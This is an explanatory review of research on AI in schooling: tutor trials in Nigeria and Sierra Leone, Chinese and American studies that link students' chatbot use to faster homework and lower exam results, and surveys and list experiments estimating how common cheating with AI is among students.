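Stronger pupils gained more in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The estimates from Sierra Leone imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who started 1 SD above average in maths, and 0.06 SD for a pupil who started 1 SD below. In Nigeria, better-off students also gained more than poorer ones, some of whom had hardly used a computer before.

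Older adaptive software had the opposite pattern, with particularly large gains for weaker pupils, according to J-PAL. One possible reason is that this software chose questions at each pupil's level, whereas the chatbot lessons followed the syllabus for the grade. A pupil who can't yet multiply 3 by 2 will get little from a lesson on 3(x − 2). Difficulty with reading is another possible reason. Teachers in Sierra Leone complained of it, but pupils' reading scores there did not predict who gained.

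Girls gained about as much as boys in Sierra Leone. In Nigeria they appeared to gain much more, though De Simone and colleagues caution that this may be due to one girls-only school that had been behind the others.

The trials excluded some pupils. The Nigerian trial chose schools with computer labs, which excludes many of the schools where teachers are scarcest. In Sierra Leone, pupils had to be at least 13, and the trial left out some classes with many younger children. Pupils in grade 7, the youngest grade, scored slightly lower with Gemini (−0.08 SD), while those in grade 8 gained about 0.35 SD. Grade 7 had only 16 classes, which is too few to conclude that age explains the difference.

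Language is another barrier, because chatbots work best in languages with a large amount of text online. *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that South African teachers have to adapt mostly American tools to a country with 12 official languages. One teacher in Sierra Leone was delighted to find Gemini explaining the laws of indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. It is unclear how well Gemini explained them, and a trial of an AI tutor in a language like Krio would be more informative for many African schools than another in English.

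### In addition to a teacher or in place of one

None of the three African trials replaced teachers with AI. The Nigerian programme needed 18 additional hours of a teacher's time for each group of about 30 students, so a country that copied it would need more teaching time. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led every lesson, and one found the Gemini lessons harder to manage because pupils were "calling from all angles" for help. Rori required the least from teachers, but pupils used it in addition to their normal lessons.

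The closest test of replacing teachers used older software. In El Salvador, Büchel and colleagues (2022) gave some primary classes extra maths lessons with a teacher. Other classes got the same number of extra lessons on learning software, with either a teacher or only a technical supervisor in the room. Pupils learned more with the software than with a teacher alone, and having a teacher in the software lessons added little. Many of the teachers were poorly qualified, as they are in other places where governments might consider replacing teachers. However, the pupils kept their ordinary lessons and had an adult in the room. In the studies of adaptive software that J-PAL reviewed, results were consistently good when the software supplemented teaching and mixed when it replaced teaching.

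AI may do more to make up for teachers' lack of training than for a lack of teachers. Twelve teachers in the Sierra Leone focus groups described learning from Gemini themselves. One had always told pupils just to "put a zero" in an empty column and now knew to call it a placeholder. This gap is small, but a teacher with little training may have hundreds like it. In the Turkish trial, however, the pupils of weaker teachers did worse after their teachers got an AI assistant, which is a reason to measure pupils' learning before relying on AI to fill such gaps. A trial in Bogotá may provide some of this evidence. IPA's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*, part of a series on three randomised trials of educational technology, describes its AI lesson planner for maths teachers.

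More evidence on pupils is coming. J-PAL lists continuing research on maths chatbots in Jordan and the Philippines, and the World Bank's *The future is Africa* mentions pilots of adaptive learning in Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia and Mali. EdTech Hub's *Learners in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that children in low- and middle-income countries probably use AI outside school more than current data suggest. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, a manager at the bank, argues that the effects of such unsupervised use could outweigh the gains from carefully designed programmes.

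### Some help or a second-class substitute

The case for using AI tutors now is that today's pupils will leave school before the teacher shortage ends. Fewer than two thirds of pupils in Sierra Leone finish junior secondary school, and a 13-year-old there will have left long before the country has enough maths teachers. In a class with no teacher, an AI tutor only has to help pupils learn more than they would without one.

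Critics worry that the stopgap will become permanent. The Teacher Task Force, an alliance of governments, UN agencies and other organisations, warns in *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) of underfunded "teacherless" models that widen inequality. Under such a model, poorer children would have only the AI, while richer children would have a teacher who uses it. The Task Force calls on governments to treat teachers as irreplaceable.

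To expand schooling quickly, many countries hired contract or community teachers on worse terms than regular staff. UNESCO says this can create a two-tier system, but those teachers also allowed more children to go to school, so both sides of the debate over AI tutoring could cite it as a precedent.

Neither side knows how much pupils learn from an AI tutor when they have no teacher at all. If they learn almost nothing, as one might expect from the low use in the US reading trials, the tutor is a poor substitute even for a badly trained teacher. If they learn a lot, withholding it would be hard to justify, but governments would also be more tempted to stop recruiting teachers. A government could limit that risk by tying its spending on AI tutors to a published number of funded teaching posts, so that any loss of posts would at least be obvious.

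People who argue that some help is better than none also tend to assume that human help is too expensive. Vota disputes this, citing phone tutoring trials by the organisation Youth Impact in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Tutoring children through calls to basic phones and text messages raised their numeracy by 0.32 standard deviations for about $11 per child. In Nepal and the Philippines, government teachers made the calls, and their pupils gained at least as much as those whose tutors worked for charities.

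Economists compare such programmes in learning-adjusted years of schooling, where one unit is what a pupil learns in a year in a high-performing school system. Phone tutoring produced 3.6 of these years per $100. The Nigerian programme produced between 0.6 and 1.9, depending on how long the gains last. De Simone and colleagues advise using such figures only for rough rankings. If the cost per student fell to $9, the cost of adding one more student, and the effect stayed the same, the Nigerian programme would produce between about 3 and 10. That would be competitive, but it is a projection for a larger programme. Phone tutoring has already worked in five countries, without a computer lab or an internet connection.

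## Homework logs and exam results of students using AI freely

Most students use a general chatbot on their own phone rather than an AI tutor chosen by a researcher or school, and nobody makes them try the exercise first. Two studies from 2026 measured how homework and test results changed as this use spread. One followed pupils in a Chinese county for almost three years, and the other analysed ten years of records from an American maths platform.

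### Nine schools in central China

Strömberg and colleagues studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of secondary pupils in a county of more than a million people. In late June 2025, the local education bureau asked them when they had first used generative AI. The share who had used it rose from almost none in September 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. Most used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

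The bureau also supplied 30 months of results from closed-book exams, which the pupils took every month in seven to nine subjects. They did their weekend homework on a platform that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment.

The study uses difference-in-differences to compare pupils who started using AI in a given month with pupils who never used it. Scores are percentages of the average among pupils not using AI. Before the AI users started, their exam scores, homework scores and homework times were almost the same as those of pupils who never used it, and followed the same trends.

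| Outcome | Change among AI users | Which users and when |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | 6 to 10 months after starting |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes | 6 to 10 months after starting |
| Monthly exams | −20% (1.4 SD) | 6 to 10 months after starting |
| Monthly exams | −13% | Average of all months since starting |
| Each entrance exam | −7% | All users in June 2025 |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% (1.5 SD) | Users who started at least two years earlier |
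| College entrance exam | −18% (1.3 SD) | Users who started at least two years earlier |

Homework that had taken 64 minutes now took 45. Losses on monthly exams were small in the first month and grew for about half a year, while pupils kept getting faster at their homework. Strömberg and colleagues think the losses grew because pupils needed time to learn how to hand the work over to a chatbot, and because gaps in their knowledge accumulated.

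Homework marks became misleading, because among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher marks went with lower exam scores. Teachers could easily have missed this, since each sees a pupil in only one subject, and drops of 20% in one subject occurred in about 4% of cases even without AI. The county's average exam score also fell slowly at first, by an estimated 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024. By June 2025, when far more pupils were using AI, the estimated fall had reached 9.9%.

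### The entrance exams

The most quoted figures, falls of 24% and 18%, apply only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years when they took the entrance exams in June 2025. Among all AI users, the average fall was about 7%. About 78% of the pupils who took these exams used AI, so the average fall across all pupils was 5% to 6%. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) wrongly describes the 24% and 18% figures as falls in overall student performance.

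Most users had started recently, and the entrance exams cover several years of material. A pupil who first used a chatbot in January 2025 had learned most of that material without it. Monthly exams mainly test recent lessons, so the damage appears there sooner.

The entrance exams provide weaker evidence than the monthly ones because pupils take each entrance exam only once, so Strömberg and colleagues had to use an ordinary exam from the month before a pupil started using AI as the baseline. But a simpler comparison, which adjusts for earlier scores and family background, gives similar losses of 23% and 14% for the two-year users. Outside experts write the entrance exams and mark them without knowing whose paper they are reading, so changes in teachers' marking can't explain the losses.

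### Who outsourced their homework

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what pupils typed into their chatbots, so they used the time spent on each assignment to infer whether pupils had outsourced their homework. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment. The researchers therefore classed AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing homework, and those who took less than 45 minutes as outsourcing it fully. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes and 50% took less than 45.

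The fastest pupils using AI scored about as high on homework as chatbots of the time did on similar questions, but very low on exams. This pattern would be expected if they had chatbots do their homework. Surprisingly, the pupils without AI included no comparable group of fast workers, even though pupils can also copy from classmates.

The remaining 19% of established users took at least 50 minutes, and almost none took more than 65. Their exam scores were about the same as those of pupils without AI who spent the same time, but their homework scores were better, which suggests that they did use AI for homework. Even for these pupils, AI may have lowered exam scores slightly. They had been average pupils before AI, but the non-users they now matched mostly spent less time than average on homework and therefore tended to have slightly lower exam scores.

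Commentators disagree about what this minority proves. *The 50 percent problem*, an earlier version of Riley's article, reports that The Economist concluded that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it intelligently. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that AI users do equally well or better when study time is held constant. Riley objects that controlling for study time removes the main finding.

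Riley is right about the total effect, because AI does harm partly by cutting study time. Comparing pupils who spent the same time on homework shows only whether an hour with AI teaches as much as an hour without it. In this county it apparently taught about as much, but not more. Richards's claim of "better" may rest on a spike in exam scores among AI users who spent 75 minutes or more on homework. Strömberg told Riley that 20 pupils made up this group, each for a single month.

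The comparison also doesn't show that longer homework would have protected the other 81%. It groups pupils by what they did after they started using AI, and a pupil who gives up on school will rush homework and do badly in exams with or without a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge that the link between homework time and exam scores may not be causal. They suggest the slower pupils may have had stricter parents, or a better idea of how to learn with AI. They think differences in motivation are a less likely explanation, since the two groups had similar exam scores beforehand.

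Lost homework time probably can't account for the whole fall in exam scores either. Pupils studied for 42 to 44 hours a week, including 35 in class. Those with AI saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours, about 5% or 6% of the total, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Pupils may learn more from homework than from other study time because it makes them recall what they know. Those who have AI do their weekend homework may also have it do smaller tasks during the week, and then understand less of the next lesson.

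### Sex, attainment and income

| Group | Effect on monthly exams after 6 to 10 months |
|---|---|
| Girls | −18.4% |
| Boys | −21.6% |
| Lowest third by earlier exam scores | −16% |
| Highest third by earlier exam scores | −24% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | −24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | −17% |
| Up to one hour of AI use a week | −5% |
| Five hours or more of AI use a week | −30% |

Boys and girls were about equally likely to use AI, but boys reported using it for longer, which explains most of the difference between them. Teachers said older pupils had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, which may be why they lost less.

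AI narrowed the attainment gap by lowering the strongest pupils' scores the most. However, the losses are percentages of the average score of all pupils, and strong pupils had more points to lose. If the top third had started at about 112 and the bottom third at about 88, the top third would have lost roughly 21% of its own score and the bottom third roughly 18%. A simpler analysis also found no extra loss for strong pupils on the college entrance exam, but did find one on the high-school exam.

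The study reports income only as a predictor of who used AI, and doesn't report whether richer or poorer pupils lost more. Pupils from families with incomes of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than those from families with less than 200 yuan, and pupils from the richest families were 7 points more likely. But the income records look unreliable, because they put about half the families below 500 yuan ($70) a month in a county where annual output per person is nearly $6,000.

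The losses also varied by subject: 27% in the social sciences, 22% in science and maths, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Most randomised trials test maths, programming or foreign languages, so they don't cover the social sciences, where the losses here were largest.

### Is a loss this large plausible?

A fall of 1.4 standard deviations would take a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 8th percentile. Demombynes, writing for the World Bank, calls a fall that size extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. It is more than four times as large as the gain in the Nigerian after-school programme.

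Part of the explanation is that pupils' averages over seven to nine subjects vary less than their marks in a single subject, so the same loss amounts to more standard deviations. In maths alone, the loss was 0.84 SD. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the Turkish school trial found a similar percentage loss of 17%. But that was only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in maths. A loss expressed as a percentage of the average score depends on how hard the test is, so the two studies agree less closely than the percentages suggest.

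Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, lists other weaknesses. Pupils reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the study includes little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers write and mark the monthly exams and might have changed them as AI spread. The study addresses this concern well because pupils in grades 9 and 12 also took county-wide exams, with the same questions in every school, and AI users' scores on those fell by about 23%.

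The starting dates are a more serious problem, because teachers asked pupils to look up when they had registered with each AI app, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues reply that mistakes would show in the data. If pupils had started earlier than they said, their exam scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, which didn't happen. If they had registered early but used the app seriously only later, the losses would seem to build up more slowly but would eventually reach the same size.

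This reply doesn't explain the earliest start dates. Among pupils who said they had started using AI in September or October 2022, scores had fallen by about 25% five months later. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and pupils in mainland China needed a VPN to reach it. Doubao, one of the most popular apps in the county, came out in August 2023. These pupils could therefore have had a capable chatbot for only three or four of the five months. Yet their scores fell more than those of pupils who started in early 2025 with far better tools, who saw a 16% drop in five months.

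Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the losses shrank because pupils or teachers adapted. Another possibility is that some pupils misremembered when they started, or counted older homework apps as generative AI. This uncertainty especially affects the most quoted results, because every pupil in the two-year group reported starting by June 2023, before Doubao existed.

Demombynes suggests that some other event may have both pushed pupils towards AI and lowered their scores. In parts of China, for example, many parents move away for work, and their children's results suffer. Strömberg and colleagues answer that large falls were very rare without AI. Scores fell by more than 20% over half a year for only five pupils who weren't using it. Demombynes accepts that such events can't be the main cause, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

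The answer is strong, but it makes the data look unusual. Among thousands of teenagers followed for up to three years, one would expect more than five to fall that far because of illness, bereavement or loss of interest in school. Averaging over months and subjects smooths out a few bad days, but not a lasting decline.

Pupils in this county finished homework faster and got better marks on it but did worse in exams, so it is likely that AI reduced their learning. The size of the loss will remain uncertain until a study elsewhere finds a similar one, ideally using records of AI use instead of pupils' memories.

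### Word problems and graph problems

The American study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), uses records instead of surveying students. The records come from ALEKS, a maths platform with more than four million students a year. McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, employs four of the five researchers, and the fifth has been an intern there.

The study compares two kinds of exercise. For example, the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 could appear as a word problem that asks for the full price of a ticket if three friends each get $2 off and together pay $5 more than two full-price tickets cost. A student can paste that into a chatbot and copy back the answer, 11. The equation could also appear as a graph problem, in which the student has to draw the lines y = 3(x − 2) and y = 2x + 5 on the screen and mark where they cross. A chatbot that only reads text is much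 less help with that.

If students were using AI to skip the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared. Changes that affect both kinds equally, such as weaker students or a faster website, don't affect this comparison. ALEKS added no generative AI during the period, so any effect would come from outside tools.

The records cover 3.2 million exercises from 2015 to 2025. The table shows the change in time spent on word problems relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The last two rows come from a separate set of 12.2 million responses to an ALEKS placement test, which colleges use to decide which maths course new students may take.

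| Setting | Change in time on word problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Practice, middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| Practice, high school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| Practice, college | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |
| Placement test without supervision | −11.6% | −16.3% to −6.5% |
| Placement test under supervision | 0% | −3.0% to +3.1% |

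FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the average time older students spent on a word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. The researchers suspect that a minority of students who spend only seconds on a problem pull the average down.

The supervised placement test is a good check on whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, because they would then have been quicker under supervision too. The age pattern also fits chatbot use, since older students do more work alone and have easier access to chatbots, though parents might also be present when fifth-graders do their homework.

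Before ChatGPT, older students were getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the true effect of AI is larger, about 36% in college and 37% in high school. Rismanchian and colleagues sensibly use the smaller figures, because nobody knows whether it would have.

### Did the students learn less?

New college students usually take the ALEKS placement test first without supervision, then practise on the platform and take it again. To measure what they had learned, Rismanchian and colleagues used a question that the test adds to each session regardless of how well the student is doing. In supervised tests over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to their odds on graph problems.

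Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A student who gets 80% of word problems right has odds of 4 to 1. A 25% fall in those odds reduces them to 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd reports that the share of correct answers fell from about 80% to 60% and equates this with the 25% fall in odds. A fall from 80% to 60% right would reduce the odds by more than 60%.

The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and its 95% interval ranges from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds of a correct answer. A student who used to get 80% of questions right could now get anywhere from 69% to almost 80%. The evidence that students sped through word problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they learned less.

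When students answered the same kind of question without supervision, their odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85% relative to graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use plausibly explains both a fall under supervision and a rise without it. But the two changes could have different causes. For example, if students' reading had got worse after the pandemic, their supervised scores would fall on word problems but not on graphs, while AI use would raise scores on unsupervised tests. Weaker reading wouldn't explain why students practised faster, so AI remains the better explanation for the whole pattern. Still, the evidence is less conclusive than the study suggests.

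The study also can't link a student's practice to that student's later result. The practice times come mostly from school and college courses, and the test answers come from students entering college. The study doesn't observe AI use either. AI use may lower scores in another way, because ALEKS selects what to teach based on the answers it receives. If a student pastes in a chatbot's answers, the platform may mark word problems as mastered and offer less practice on them.

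The method will become harder to use because AI systems can now read images and operate a web browser, so they can increasingly do graph problems as well. Once students outsource both kinds of exercise to AI, the difference between the two will shrink even if students learn less from each.

### What students ask chatbots for

Companies that run chatbots can see the requests missing from both studies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers and offload their thinking, according to FutureEd. Many other students may use the same chatbots for explanations, and some do both in one conversation.

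An AI company's chat logs can't show what students learn. A student who asks for the full solution to 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 may be copying homework or checking their own answer, and one who asks for an explanation may still copy the last line. The company doesn't know how either student does in the exam. It also has logs only from its own product, while a student may use one chatbot for explanations and another for answers.

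Rismanchian and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Rismanchian, which followed 70 undergraduates through a philosophy course and used their behaviour and the content of their work to detect cases where AI had done most of it. About 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment, and between 41% and 70% did so at least once. More than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. In the Chinese county, by contrast, hardly any of the pupils who denied using AI finished their homework suspiciously fast. They may have been more honest or had less reason to lie, but the difference is another reason to repeat the Chinese study with better records.

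### Why the trials found better results

Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of randomised experiments and found a gain of 0.18 SD, while the Chinese study found a loss several times as large. Students in most of the experiments worked for a set time, whereas the Chinese pupils could stop as soon as they had something to hand in.

In the trials, researchers also chose which AI tool pupils used. Strömberg and colleagues note that AI tutors were often free or cheap in China too, but most pupils preferred chatbots that gave quick answers.

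The length of a study also affects how much loss it can detect. Exam losses in China took about six months to develop fully, so a trial that tested students after one week would have found little loss. The Turkish trial did find an immediate loss, possibly because the researchers had loaded the exercises into the chatbot, so students could get answers with almost no effort. Losses may grow partly because people become less persistent after using AI. In three short experiments in 2026, Grace Liu, Brian Christian and others found that people who had been helped by AI gave up sooner on later tasks without it, as Rismanchian and colleagues report.

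The observational studies and the trials agree more closely when the task is the same. Both observational studies, like the Turkish trial, concern practice exercises that prepare students for similar exam questions, whereas the gains in Berlin and Vermont came from reading about a new topic. However, the Chinese pupils who used AI and kept up their homework time only matched the scores of similar pupils without AI. They should have scored higher if chatbots made each hour of homework more productive.

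Some of the difference may also come from selection bias, since students in the observational studies were not randomly assigned to use AI. A school system could test this by randomly assigning some classes to do homework in a supervised room after school without AI, and others to spend the same time in a room where AI is allowed. If outsourcing homework to AI caused the losses, students who had been using AI should recover more in the classes without it.

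Strömberg and colleagues suggest that parents and teachers monitor homework time instead of homework marks, and that schools give more weight to closed-book exams. Monitoring time would work only as long as pupils don't know about it, because they could paste in an answer after two minutes and leave the assignment open for another hour to look diligent.

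## Surveys that measure AI cheating

Timing records such as those from ALEKS can show that students probably had help, but not whether they broke a rule. Surveys can ask about rule-breaking, and their headline figures for AI cheating range from 5% to almost 60%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. Some surveys ask students what they have done themselves, some let students answer without admitting to anything, and others ask students what happens at their school.

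### High schools before and after ChatGPT

Cheating was common in American high schools long before students had chatbots. In surveys by Stanford researchers, 60% to 70% of students reported at least one kind of cheating in the previous month, according to an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Education. An article in the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan cites older studies in which the share was above 80%.

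The Stanford researchers told the university's Graduate School of Education that their surveys ask about specific acts, such as copying material word for word or looking at someone else's answers during a test, rather than whether students cheat. Students can admit to these acts without calling themselves cheats, which is one reason the figures are so high.

In *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), Lee and colleagues compared answers from three high schools before and after ChatGPT came out and found that self-reported cheating had stayed fairly stable. In *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues surveyed 4,354 students at six high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release and also concluded that AI had not changed the pattern of cheating.

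The number of students who cheat can stay the same while their methods change. For example, if 65 of 100 students cheat in a given month and 25 of them switch from copying a friend's homework to using a chatbot, the total is still 65. The total also doesn't measure how often each student cheats. A student who copied one assignment last year and had AI write ten this year counts once in each year.

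Larger surveys by Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford, show signs of such a switch. It questioned 13,524 high school students in early 2024, 22,460 in the following school year and 6,499 in autumn 2025. *When AI Replaces the Friend Who "Helped" With Chemistry Homework* (Challenge Success, 2026) reports that students worked together against instructions less often and copied homework slightly less, while unauthorised use of chatbots rose slightly. Most other kinds of cheating barely changed. These are averages for different groups of students, so they can't show that the same students switched from copying to AI. If they did, the number of cheats may not have grown, but each could cheat more often, because a chatbot is available for every assignment, while a friend must have done the homework first and be willing to share it.

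### What UK students admit to

In 2025, researchers at Edinburgh Napier University ran one of the largest UK surveys on the subject, covering more than 6,000 students at seven universities. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that almost a third did not use AI for their studies. Of those who did, 67% said they wouldn't use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. But 5.2% of habitual users said they used it most of the time or always even when they knew it was forbidden.

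Two of the researchers had earlier reported a higher figure in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (Gow and Illingworth, 2026), which previewed the survey when it had over 7,000 responses. More than 10% of students admitted to using AI for all or most assessments despite being told not to, and a further 20% sometimes did so. In both versions, about a third of students don't rule out breaking a ban, but the share who do so habitually is twice as high in the earlier one. The researchers may have removed some responses or calculated the percentages for different groups.

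Gow and Illingworth point out that their figure is similar to earlier estimates that 10% to 15% of students engaged in contract cheating, which means getting someone else to do the work, usually for money. If some students who would have paid an essay writer now use a free chatbot instead, the total amount of cheating at universities may have changed as little as it did in the high schools.

All these figures depend on students being honest, and many in the philosophy course described earlier denied using AI despite clear signs of it.

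### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive act is without asking anyone to admit to it. Researchers randomly divide students into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, such as "winter is my favourite season", and reports only how many are true. The other group gets the same list plus a statement about cheating.

If the first group reports an average of 2.20 true statements and the second 2.29, the difference of 0.09 implies that about 9% of students have cheated. Students are assigned their lists at random, so the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages. A student who answers "3" doesn't reveal which three statements are true.

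Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method at a Vietnamese university in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The 457 students given four harmless statements said that an average of 1.821 applied to them. The average was 2.058 among the 467 students who were also given a statement about cheating with ChatGPT. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated this way. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% said they had.

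The same students were much more open about their plans. When asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT in the future, about the same as the 21.6% estimated from a separate list. They may have felt that a university could punish them only for cheating they had already done.

*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) found a similar gap among students recruited through a website that pays people to answer surveys. In August 2024, 8.9% said when asked directly that they had used AI to cheat in the past 12 months, while the list experiment implied that 21.9% had.

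The UK gap could mean that more than half of the cheats lied when asked directly, but it could also come from a difference in the answer options. The direct question had a third answer, "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", which 9.4% of students chose. The list had no such option, so unsure students had to choose whether to count the statement. Adding the 9.4% to those who said yes gives 18.3%, close to the estimate from the list. The Vietnamese students could answer only yes or no to the direct question, so concealment is a better explanation for the gap there.

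### How precise the estimates are

List experiments need very large samples because the harmless statements add random variation. The 95% intervals run from about 10% to 37% in Vietnam and about 9% to 35% in the UK. Nguyen and Goto would have needed about 22,000 students in a list experiment to match the precision they got by asking 457 directly.

Results for small groups are even less reliable. In the Vietnamese study, the estimated share who had cheated was about 33% among women in their later years at university, 43 percentage points higher than among women in their first two years. That implies an impossible rate of about minus 10% for the second group. The study's advice that universities watch particular groups more closely therefore has little support.

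Careless answers can also distort the result. A student picking numbers at random would average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If a tenth of students did this, a true cheating rate of 10% would appear as about 14%. Newton avoided this bias by giving both groups the same number of possible answers and including questions to catch people who weren't paying attention. In his pilot, many students failed one of these questions because they gave the position of the only true statement instead of how many were true. He then reworded the question and added an example.

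The gap between direct and indirect answers is barely statistically significant in each study. But the two studies, done in different countries, found almost the same gap, which makes it more believable that direct questions miss a good deal of cheating.

### The largest survey

In spring 2024, Igor Chirikov and his colleagues used an indirect method to survey a far larger sample, with more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 US research universities. They published the results in *Science* in May 2026.

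Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California, Berkeley, reports that about two thirds of the students used generative AI and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. That would be about 6% of all students. Other accounts give the 9% as a share of all students, which would put the rate among AI users at 13% or 14%. Both rates for AI users are well below the 26% implied by the UK list experiment.

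Among daily users of AI, 26% had cheated with it, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor that frequent use might lead to cheating, or that students inclined to cheat might use AI more. Opportunity alone could also explain the difference, since daily users have about 30 times as many occasions to cheat as monthly users, though they were less than four times as likely to have done so.

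Students outside science, technology, engineering and maths cheated more than students in those fields. Women, low-income students and students from underrepresented racial groups used AI less, but this doesn't show that those who did use it were more honest.

In Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026), Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University question the survey's differences in reported cheating between subjects. The survey asked about submitting AI-generated content as one's own work while knowing that this might not be allowed. They argue that this wording covers an essay or a lab report, but not a multiple-choice quiz for which a chatbot supplied the answers. Biology courses at large universities rely heavily on such quizzes, so the low share of biology students who reported cheating (5%) may reflect the type of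 test more than the students' honesty.

*Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) cites a survey by Paustian and Slinger in which 39% of students said they had used AI to answer exam or quiz questions, but only 7% to write whole assignments. A survey that asked only about whole assignments would have missed most of this use, though some of the quizzes may have allowed AI.

The wording of the question may also explain why the US estimate is so much lower than those from Vietnam and the UK. Students in the Vietnamese and UK surveys decided for themselves what counted as cheating with AI, so they could include using it for a quiz or an outline. The US survey counted only students who had handed in AI-generated content knowing that it might be against the rules. The dates don't explain the difference, since the UK survey covered roughly the same academic year as the US one and the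 Vietnamese survey took place a year earlier. Chance may explain some of it, because the intervals for both smaller studies extend down to about 9%.

### What teenagers say about their schools

Estimates of AI cheating are highest when surveys ask students about other people. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson et al., 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Pew asked the teenagers how often, as far as they knew, students at their school used chatbots to cheat on schoolwork. About a third (34%) said extremely or very often and 25% said somewhat often, a total of 59%. Another 14% said rarely or never, and 15% weren't sure.

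Pew calculated these shares out of all the teenagers surveyed, including the 12% it didn't ask this question because they were homeschooled or had never heard of chatbots. Among those it did ask, 67% said cheating happened at least somewhat often.

Neither figure measures the share of students who cheat. If three students in a class of 30 paste in a chatbot's answers every week and everyone knows about it, all 30 could truthfully say that cheating happens very often, even though only 10% of the class cheats.

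Teenagers who used chatbots for schoolwork were more likely to report regular cheating by other students, at 76%. They may recognise it more easily, or assume that others use chatbots the way they do. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) notes that Pew didn't ask teenagers whether they had used chatbots to write essays or other assignments, so these beliefs can't be compared with students' own cheating. Pew did ask how much of their schoolwork they did with a chatbot's help, and 10% said all or most of it, though some of that help may have been allowed.

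In the preview of the Edinburgh Napier survey, 80% of students agreed that AI had increased cheating, while about 30% admitted to using it against instructions at least sometimes. Students may exaggerate how much others cheat or understate their own cheating.

An exaggerated belief about how many students cheat could still do harm. Nguyen and Goto cite research that found a strong link between cheating and seeing other students cheat. A student who thinks everyone uses a chatbot may feel foolish for spending an evening on an essay.

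### Why the figures differ

The table shows how much the questions vary.

| Survey | Date of data | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Graduate School of Education | Before ChatGPT, and 2023 | Any of several acts of cheating in the past month, with or without AI | 60% to 70%; the same or slightly lower in 2023 |
| Nguyen and Goto | May 2023 | Having cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% directly; 23.7% from a list |
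| Chirikov and colleagues | Spring 2024 | Submitting AI content as one's own, knowing it might not be allowed | At least 9% |
| Newton | August 2024 | Having used AI to cheat in the past 12 months | 8.9% directly; 21.9% from a list |
| Times Higher Education, on the Edinburgh Napier survey | 2025 | Using AI most of the time or always, though told not to | 5.2% of habitual users |
| McClain and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | How often others at school cheat with chatbots | 59% say at least somewhat often |

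Surveys that use the word "cheat" also have the problem that students disagree about what it means. In the UK survey, 85% of students said they knew their university's rules on AI. But when Newton asked students to describe how they had cheated, many who had answered "no" or "unsure" also described their use of AI. One student with dyslexia had AI turn research notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and called this cheating. Another student had AI paraphrase an essay and said this wasn't cheating. The most common use students described was asking AI for a plan or ideas, with 44 comments, while 29 comments were about having it write the work.

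Schools often leave open what counts as cheating with AI, too. In *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?* (Prothero, 2026), Michael Robb, head of research at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, says children are probably "filling in the gaps themselves". Robb watched his own son use ChatGPT on a maths problem and couldn't tell whether it was giving him too much help. A student who breaks a ban on AI by asking a chatbot to explain a mistake may sincerely answer "no" when a survey asks about cheating.

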